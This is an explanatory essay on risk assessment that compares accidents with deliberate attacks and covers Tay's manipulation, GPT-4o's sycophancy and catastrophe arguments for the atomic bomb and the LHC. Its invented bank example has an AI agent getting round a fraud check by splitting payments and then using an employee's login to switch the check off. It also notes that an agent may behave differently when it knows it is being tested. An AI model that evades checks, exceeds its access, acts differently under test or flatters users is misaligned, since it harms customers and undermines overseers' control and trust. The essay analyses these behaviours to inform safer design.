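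The organisation now improves security at the first site until an attack there succeeds only 5% of the time. Its security manager reports that the expected loss has fallen from 50 to 5. But the attacker can see the new fences and goes to the second site, where the expected loss is still 30. If $p$ is the chance of success at each site and $x$ the loss, the expected loss is

$$L = \max(p_1x_1,\; p_2x_2) = \max(5,\; 30) = 30$$

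If the danger at the first site were an electrical fault, the manager would be right. A fault that occurs once a year and destroys the site half the time also has an expected loss of 50. A safeguard that cuts the chance of destruction to 5% does reduce the expected loss to 5, because making the first site safer does not make a fault at the second more likely.

The formula also shows where the organisation wasted money. Cutting the attacker's chance of success at the first site from 50% to 30% would have been enough to bring the expected loss down to 30. The further cut to 5% achieves nothing until the second site is better protected too.

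Attackers can also give up. If this one thinks an attack is worth the trouble only when the expected damage is at least 40, the new security ends the attacks altogether. The same improvement therefore has three possible values:

| Source of the danger | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at the first site | 50 | 5 |
| Attacker who moves to the second site | 50 | 30 |
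| Attacker who gives up | 50 | 0 |

### Putting probabilities on attacks

The table gives three answers because the chance of an attack depends on the defence. *Assessing risk from intelligent attacks* (Guikema and Aven, 2010) makes this its main point and compares several ways of handling it. Analysts can model attackers' choices with game theory, ask experts for the probability of each attack, or describe uncertainties that probabilities and expected values don't capture. They can also ignore the probability of attack and protect the most valuable targets. This last approach could go badly wrong in the two-site example, because the first site remains the most valuable however well the organisation protects it. It makes more sense when losing one target would be far worse than any other loss.

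Instead of choosing a single method, Guikema and Aven proposed showing decision-makers the result under each set of assumptions and letting them judge how likely each set is. The organisation's directors would see all three rows of the table. If they thought the attacker had a 70% chance of moving and a 30% chance of giving up, they could calculate the expected loss as $0.7 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 0 = 21$.

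IRGC's *Comparing Methods for Terrorism Risk Assessment with Methods in Cyber Security* (2015), a report on a workshop of researchers from both fields, records that many considered classic probabilistic assessment inappropriate for deliberate threats. Defenders often don't know who the attackers are or what they want, and past attacks are a poor guide to future ones once attackers change their methods. But some analysts with large data sets thought existing tools could estimate most cyber risks accurately.

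Both sides can be right about different attackers. The invented bank may face thousands of fraud attempts a week from people who try every bank they can reach, so it can count them. It has no such record for a skilled gang that picks this bank and spends six months studying its AI agent. Even then, the bank can hire testers to estimate how often an attack would succeed if someone tried it. It would lose that information if it refused to use any probabilities.

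Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues, in *Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk in Cyber Security*, wanted figures for attacks that an organisation could add to its figures for accidents. They began with a formula that works for both:

$$R = h \times V \times D$$

Here $h$ is the number of threatening events a year, $V$ is the chance that each one causes a loss, and $D$ is the damage. For a storm, engineers can estimate $h$ from weather records, and a stronger power line does not change it. For a targeted attack, Pieters and colleagues estimate $h$ from the attacker's resources and strategy. They assume the defender chooses defences first and the attacker then makes the best choice available.

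Suppose a gang has 1,000 hours a year and each attempt on the bank takes 10 hours. It makes 100 attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs the bank $50,000, for a yearly loss of $100,000. The bank then adds a check that doubles the time per attempt and halves the chance of success. The gang can now make only 50 attempts, of which 1% succeed, so the loss falls to $25,000. An analyst who kept the number of attempts, $h$, at 100 would have predicted $50,000. If the gang instead moves to another bank, this bank loses nothing, but the public may be no better off.

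The method assumes that the attacker is rational and requires the analyst to guess the attacker's resources. Pieters and colleagues do not claim that it can predict future attacks accurately. The method would have been little use for flight 9525, because the co-pilot was not comparing targets by effort and reward. But he did adapt to the safeguards by waiting until the captain had left the cockpit.

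### One design problem or two

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that organisations should treat safety and security as one design problem. She would have them start with the losses they cannot accept, identify the system states that could lead to those losses, and design controls to prevent those states. They would ask how a control might fail only near the end, when they would consider attacks alongside mistakes and faults.

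Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by making them spin too fast. A software bug or a confused operator can also make a centrifuge spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter prevents the damage in all these cases, so the engineer who installs it doesn't have to identify an attacker first.

This approach might have exposed the gap in the door rules. The rule-makers asked how to keep intruders out of the cockpit. If they had started from the loss of the aircraft, they would have asked who could fly it into the ground, and the answer includes its pilots. They might also have looked beyond the door. An automatic warning told the co-pilot to pull up 25 seconds before the impact, but the aircraft did nothing to stop the descent. A system that took control near the ground could save a plane whose pilot was lost or suicidal, but it could also cause crashes.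 In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings, and 346 people died.

A good objection to merging the two fields completely is that a limiter which has survived ten years of faults may fail the first day someone tries to disable it. The two-site example also shows that an organisation can design good protection for each site and still spend its money in the wrong place if it ignores how an attacker will respond. A company can reasonably use one analysis to find hazards and conflicts between safeguards, then test and budget separately for accidents and attacks.

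### Sorting AI risks by intent

Koessler and Schuett apply the distinction between misuse, accident and structural risk to AI companies. These risks call for different tests. If the bank's AI agent sometimes misreads an account number, that is an accident risk, and the bank can estimate its size from a large sample of ordinary requests. If fraudsters can talk the agent into sending them money, that is misuse, and the bank needs testers who try to break the agent and try again after every repair. If every bank cuts its trained staff because its competitors did, and one faulty model then leaves millions of customers with nobody to call, the risk is structural. No single bank can remove it, so regulators or the whole industry would have to act.

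Real cases can combine these. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for instance, posted abuse in 2016 after users set out to provoke it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from published frameworks, uses a finer scheme that codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is an unexpected one. A separate label covers risks whose source leaves the cause or intent unclear.

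The repository codes cause and intent separately, so it can classify harm that an AI system causes intentionally. The three-way scheme has no obvious category for such harm, because "misuse" requires a person who means harm and "accident" suggests that nothing was working towards the outcome.

### Where agent-caused harm belongs

Agent-caused harm is harm from actions that an AI agent chose as means to a goal, though no person intended the harm. It has happened outside the laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The bank could face a smaller version. A manager tells the agent to clear the day's delayed payments by five o'clock, but a fraud check is holding some of them. The agent has three ways to finish, with invented figures:

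| Route | Chance of finishing the task | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person to approve the payments | 60% | $0 |
| Split the payments so that each is too small to trigger the check | 90% | $20,000 |
| Use an employee's login to switch off the check | 80% | $500,000 |

Suppose the agent takes whichever route is most likely to finish the task. It splits the payments, some of which are fraudulent, and the expected harm is $18,000. The bank discovers this and blocks split payments. That would probably have fixed an ordinary software fault. But with that route blocked, the agent uses the employee's login instead, and the expected harm rises to $400,000.

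In this respect the agent is like the attacker who moves to the second site. But an attacker trying to hurt the bank would have used the login from the start, whereas the agent is trying to finish the task and the harm is a side effect. The bank can therefore make the permitted route easier, which would not work on an attacker. If enough staff are available that asking them to approve a payment works 95% of the time, the agent asks, and the expected harm falls to zero. The bank could also change the instruction so that the agent can leave doubtful payments until the next day.

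One can fairly call this an accident on the part of the people involved, because the manager gave a careless instruction and nobody wanted the losses. They are still responsible. If a director knew that the agent might evade checks and launched it anyway, the bank knowingly accepted the risk. But thinking of the losses as an accident is a poor guide to testing, because testers learn little from ten thousand easy requests about what the agent will do when a check blocks it from reaching its goal.

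Security teams call trusted people who cause harm insider threats, and that category fits some of the facts better. Like the co-pilot, the agent is inside the locked door, with working credentials and permission to act, so defences designed to keep strangers out don't apply to it. The bank can borrow measures meant for insiders, such as limiting the agent's access to what the task requires and having someone else approve large payments. But if the bank treated the agent purely as an enemy, it might keep adding barriers and never notice that the approval queue was too slow.

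Agent-caused harm therefore needs its own entry on a company's list of risks. The bank should look for it as it would for attacks, by asking which routes are open and what the agent will do when one closes. It should first fix what it controls, which is the goal, the instructions and the permitted routes. If training has left the agent with a goal other than its assigned task, fixes like a faster approval queue will not help, and the bank has to rely on the defences it would use against a hostile insider.

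The bank can investigate the agent's behaviour without settling whether a machine can have intentions. It can block the route the agent used, then give it the same task again in a copy of the system with no real money. If the harmful behaviour stops, the bank was probably dealing with an ordinary fault. If the agent finds another way round the barrier, more barriers of the same kind are unlikely to be enough. A clean result is weaker evidence than a workaround, because an agent may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

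## Two chatbots withdrawn by their makers, Tay and GPT-4o

Microsoft and OpenAI have each tested a chatbot, liked the results, released it and withdrawn it within days. In March 2016, users who set out to abuse Microsoft's Tay got it to post racist messages. After an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flattered people who were using it as OpenAI intended. The invented bank already has to worry about fraudsters, but it also has to worry that its AI agent might tell an honest customer that a terrible investment is a good idea.

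### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to learn from talking to them. Two days later, the company apologised. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) lists a lot of filtering, user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience among the preparations for the launch. Tay also gave canned answers on some sensitive subjects, so the team had evidently considered that it might post something offensive.

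The team also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China. If none of them had caused a serious incident, the rule of three would put the rate of such incidents below about 1 in 13 million users. But that limit only applies to users who behave like XiaoIce's, and Microsoft called the American setting "a radically different cultural environment". Attackers also share what they learn, so hundreds of people can soon be using a trick that one person found.

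Within a day, a group of users coordinated to make Tay post abuse. Many of the worst tweets came from people asking Tay to repeat what they typed, but it also produced some offensive answers of its own. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and did not say what the vulnerability was.

Tay's speed made the problem much worse. It averaged about 6,000 tweets an hour, or 100 a minute. Boing Boing (2016) quotes a botmaker, Dubbin, who deletes his own bot's offensive tweets by hand and was shocked that anyone would let a bot post so much. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that people should have monitored Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours, so that the public never saw the abuse. The attackers would not then have known whether they had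 succeeded. If a reviewer needs five seconds per tweet, 100 tweets a minute would keep eight or nine people busy. Microsoft could easily have afforded that for a day, or made Tay post more slowly.

### Whether anyone could have described the attack

The missing scenario was that a crowd would feed Tay abuse and Tay would publish it under Microsoft's name faster than staff could delete it. Something very similar had happened to Coca-Cola 13 months earlier. *Coca-Cola pulls ad campaign after Mein Kampf stunt* (Gayle, 2015) reports that Coca-Cola had software that turned people's tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. Gawker, a media company, built a bot that fed it lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account published them. Coca-Cola ended the campaign after three days. Microsoft could therefore have drawn most of the scenario from a list of known failures of automated Twitter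 accounts.

Miller and colleagues think, more broadly, that developers of software that changes itself in response to its users should always expect behaviour they did not anticipate. They warned about such software in 2008 and 2011, before the event, but their warnings applied equally to XiaoIce, which had no comparable scandal, so they were little help to Microsoft in deciding which product to hold back. Coca-Cola's software also failed, even though it did not learn. For a team writing tests, one specific precedent was probably more useful than a general warning about learning software.

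A premortem might have worked too. If people had been told before the launch to imagine that Tay had failed embarrassingly, someone would surely have written "Twitter users taught it to swear". But that is easy to say now, because people who know how something ended tend to overrate how predictable it was. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* cites the AI researcher Alex Champandard as saying that people could make most reply bots produce incendiary tweets, but he said so after Tay had failed.

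A fairer test is to list what else the team could reasonably have feared in early 2016. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its replies, which gave Microsoft a reason to worry about privacy. Santa Clara University's comparison of Tay and XiaoIce cites a report that people often turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, so the team might also have feared giving bad advice to someone in distress.

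| Possible fear | Reason for it in early 2016 | Would a slow launch with human reviewers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Users get Tay to post abuse | Coca-Cola's campaign | Yes |
| Tay reveals something private | It recorded conversations | Partly |
| Tay gives harmful advice to someone in distress | People confided in XiaoIce | Partly |
| Tay floods people's feeds | It posted automatically | Yes |
| Users find Tay boring | New country and audience | No |

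Microsoft could not have studied every fear on this list in depth, and the right one is easier to pick in hindsight. But a slower launch with reviewers would have helped with most of them, so the team did not need to guess which failure would come first. Tay did later flood its followers' feeds. On 30 March, five days after promising to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, Microsoft accidentally put the chatbot online during testing. Tay got stuck in a loop and posted the same message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers.

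By Microsoft's account, the attack was a "not described" surprise. But Miller and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the developers knew about the vulnerability before the release. If they did, that classification is wrong.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI gave two explanations for the GPT-4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and came within days. It said that too much attention to short-term feedback had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous", behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with much more detail.

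During one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several "reward signals", and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

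An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. A user proposes a hopeless business. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on user approval, training favours flattery when

$$0.4(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.3w \;\Rightarrow\; w > 0.4$$

Suppose the weight starts at zero and three teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.15. The honest answer stays ahead when each change is tested alone. Together the changes raise the weight to 0.45, and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI tests the combined model before launch, but in this case it had not designed its tests to catch flattery.

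### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Microsoft, by contrast, had stress-tested Tay to make ordinary conversations pleasant. OpenAI's tests for malicious use would have been more useful for Tay, and Microsoft's tests of ordinary conversation would have been more useful for GPT-4o.

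OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave a different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

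Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy in Slack but did not record it in the formal review. Either way, the decision-makers had positive numbers and a qualitative warning, and they acted on the numbers. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

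The previous version was not very safe to restore. OpenAI called it more balanced, but Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, from March. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. A company that relies on quick withdrawal should therefore check that the older version does not have the same fault.

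### When a vague warning should delay a launch

OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing the update. People who shape a chatbot's tone may dislike any change to it, and if one person's unease could stop a launch, the company would release very little. Holding the update back might also have kept real improvements from hundreds of millions of users.

But the A/B test could not settle this worry, because it measured what users like, and users often like flattery. A flattering model would probably pass, and a bigger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

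Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault in how the model behaves. Expert testers say that 70% of the faulty ones feel off, but also 15% of the sound ones. After a warning, the chance of a serious fault is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.70}{0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.15} \approx 20\%$$

If users are just as likely to approve a faulty update as a sound one, a good A/B result leaves this figure at 20%. Suppose a faulty release costs $50 million, and a week's investigation costs $2 million and would find the fault half the time. The investigation would prevent $5 million in losses on average, which is more than it costs, so the company should delay the release even though the warning is wrong four times out of five.

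The answer depends on how often testers complain about sound updates. If they disliked 60% of them, a warning would mean only a 6% chance of a serious fault, and the investigation would save about $1.5 million, less than it costs. An organisation should therefore record its testers' warnings and how each release turned out. It can also ask a worried tester for ten examples and turn them into a test, which might take a day.

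### A risk that OpenAI had already named

The missing scenario was one in which users like an update because it flatters them, so it passes the company's own tests. OpenAI could easily have anticipated this. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its release process.

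OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app that used its technology to give people AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the *Times* that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but the finding was still a good reason to be careful about treating daily return visits as a sign of a better product.

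Here too, hindsight makes the critics' case look stronger than it was. Before the April launch, OpenAI could also have worried that the new model would be worse at coding, invent more facts, mishandle what it remembered about users, or help criminals, and it had tests for several of these risks. Sycophancy stood out because the company had named it in its own standards and its testers had noticed something wrong with the model's manner.

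If employees' account is right, this surprise was "dismissed", because staff raised the problem and managers released the update anyway. If OpenAI's account is right, it is closer to "not prepared for", because the company had identified the danger but had no launch test for it. A premortem would probably have identified sycophancy, but the tone team was already discussing it. The team needed the authority to delay the launch, or a test result that counted as much as the A/B numbers.

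### Whether the changes lasted

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give expert testers' judgment more weight, announce small updates with their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI had promised users a choice of personalities.

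Some of this clearly happened. By autumn 2025 users could choose a personality, and OpenAI now measures sycophancy. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that, by OpenAI's own figures, sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, released in August 2025. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The promise to block launches is harder for outsiders to check, because they don't see the models OpenAI holds back.

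Those gains came months after the rollback. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. The April update lasted only days, so it cannot explain crises that continued through the summer. A collection of cases also cannot show how many people would have become ill without a chatbot. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 people.

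Outside specialists agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab helped compare it with GPT-4o, said it was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Much the same pressure had favoured the April update.

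Nine years after Tay became a famous example, similar failures were still happening. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). xAI blamed a code change that had made Grok too likely to echo users' posts.

The evidence on flattery in 2026 is mixed. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users think ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, though its reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's figures, since the Stanford result covers models in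 general and a company can improve on its own tests while users still meet flattery that those tests miss.

TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research in which chatbots at first rejected an absurd claim but gave in after a user repeated it for several turns. The university that did the research says AI companies have made substantial changes since. The programme's presenter also described a made-up argument to ChatGPT from each side, to see whether it favoured whoever was asking. The clinic company could run a similar test by having testers ask its assistant about stopping a medicine, first as the patient and then as a worried spouse, and count how often the medical advice changes. Testers should also keep pressing for ten or twenty turns, because a test of single answers would miss a model that gives in later.

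## The atomic bomb, the particle collider and risks judged unacceptable

In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb had to consider whether it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Sixty years later, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had to consider whether a new machine might make a black hole that would swallow the planet. Neither group had any past disasters to count, so they had to rely on arguments. Microsoft and OpenAI could withdraw their chatbots and apologise, but an error in the physicists' arguments might have left nobody alive to correct it.

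### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Edward Teller asked a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air hot enough to react too, the reaction would spread around the world.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by Horgan, includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theorists. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, then took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe said he worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller. He added that Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

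Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. In very hot air, nuclear reactions would produce the heat and fast electrons would radiate it away. The physicists therefore calculated a "safety factor", the energy lost divided by the energy gained. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely, assuming, for example, that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, with a minimum of about 1.6. They concluded that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", in a summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

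A bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius all at once, or too much of the energy would escape. By the report's figures, that would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The bomb tested in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

The three still ended by mentioning a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a fire under any circumstances.

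It is harder to say how sure people were on the morning of the test, 16 July 1945. Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere never crossed his mind, and that he was worried about a component he had helped design. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for a moment that it had happened. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. (Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so it suited him to make the earlier test sound riskier.)

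### Compton's three in a million

A story about Compton that often appears in writing about risk limits comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided the project should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the air and sea was below three in a million. In Horgan's version, he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. The figures differ by a factor of nine, and the first is a limit chosen in advance while the second is the result of a calculation.

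Both may be wrong. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no probability, and one cannot be derived from a ratio of heat lost to heat gained. Bethe's wording also became firmer over the years. Soon after the war, Time reported that he had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

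Even if the story is false, we can calculate what such a limit would have allowed. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-three-million chance equals fewer than 800. A wartime government that counted only the people then alive might well have accepted either figure to end the war sooner.

Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, this rules out any chance, but Compton accepts a small one in the same article. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. If fear of a German bomb was the reason for accepting the risk in 1942, someone should have reconsidered the decision after the surrender.

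### The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Besides black holes, people worried about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. They also worried that a collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light.

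CERN's main answer was that nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, some of them with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, expected about $10^{17}$ collisions in each of the machine's two main detectors. More than $3 \times 10^{22}$ cosmic rays of at least equal energy have struck the Earth since it formed:

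$$\frac{3 \times 10^{22}}{2 \times 10^{17}} = 150{,}000$$

Cosmic rays have exposed the Earth to the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes, and it has survived. Physicists had made a similar argument in 1999 about RHIC, an American collider. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relies partly on the survival of the Moon, whose surface cosmic rays have struck for billions of years.

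The comparison has a weakness, which is speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole might be almost at rest and stay here. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on attempts to stop the LHC, traces how physicists changed their argument about black holes as problems like this emerged:

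| Year | Reason for thinking colliders safe | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No foreseeable collider could make a black hole | In 2001, theorists calculated that the LHC might make one every second if space has extra dimensions |
| 2003 | Tiny black holes would evaporate at once | Nobody had observed this, and in 2004 two physicists called it an open question |
| 2008 | If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, certain very dense stars would no longer exist | The strongest evidence came from eight white dwarfs |

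Critics can say that CERN's conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it kept changing. CERN commissioned the reviews, and four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 one worked there. But reasons can also change because a good argument gains new support. Most physicists still expected black holes to evaporate, and William Unruh, one of the two who had called evaporation an open question, said physics would have to be really weird for it not to happen. The white dwarfs gave CERN an argument that did not depend on evaporation.

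The cosmic-ray argument had another flaw. If such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone studying the question would still be living on one of the few that survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the American collider started running. They corrected for this bias and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

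### When the argument may be wrong

CERN's physicists never published a probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the 2008 reviewers, spoke at a conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why nobody should take a number that small at face value. It is the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*, and arguments are sometimes unsound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

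$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The chance of disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the physicists' estimate from one in a billion to Mangano's $10^{-40}$ would lower the total by only about 0.1%.

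A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also describe a strangelet calculation with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

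Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his *theory* was incomplete because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test used too narrow a *model*. They ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a faulty *calculation*, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo is especially relevant because the bomb was designed at the laboratory that had ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

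The best remedy is a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall chance of disaster falls to about two in a billion. But arguments can share flaws, as pumps can share a power supply. If a tenth of flaws affected both arguments, the chance of disaster would be about one in 10 million. The physicists' argument from white dwarfs was therefore more useful than lowering an old estimate further would have been.

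The weakest number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues show how much depends on it with an example in which society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

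A physicist can fairly reply that a mistake in a safety report doesn't change the physical danger, and that many flawed arguments have true conclusions. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the formula would add almost nothing to the original estimate. The method is good for showing that nobody has established a risk as low as one in a billion, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk is one in a million.

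### The trouble with absolute limits

An unacceptable risk is one that an organisation or a law forbids taking, whatever the expected benefit. The risk of destroying all human life seems an obvious example, but a rule against it is hard to write.

A limit of zero forbids nearly everything, because nobody can prove that a new vaccine, or even a dropped pencil, has no chance of leading to the end of the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two chances cancel out. That argument works for pencils but not for a collider or an AI system, where someone can describe how such a disaster could happen.

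Any limit above zero needs a probability to compare with it, and for an unprecedented disaster nobody can verify one. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic space shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers said about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the managers' estimate would have allowed every launch and the engineers' would have allowed none. (AI companies' policies mostly avoid the problem by setting limits on what a model can do, rather than on the chance of disaster.)

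Small risks also add up. Suppose a law allows any project with less than a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation. If 1,000 projects a year just meet the limit, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 9.5% over a century. A company could also split a project that exceeds the limit into ten smaller ones that each fall under it.

Refusing to act also has risks. In 1942 the physicists believed that Germany might build the bomb first. A company that refuses to release a medical AI system because of a tiny chance of catastrophe may leave patients with worse care. If the limit applies only to action, it leaves out the harms of not acting.

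### Bands, budgets, delay and consent

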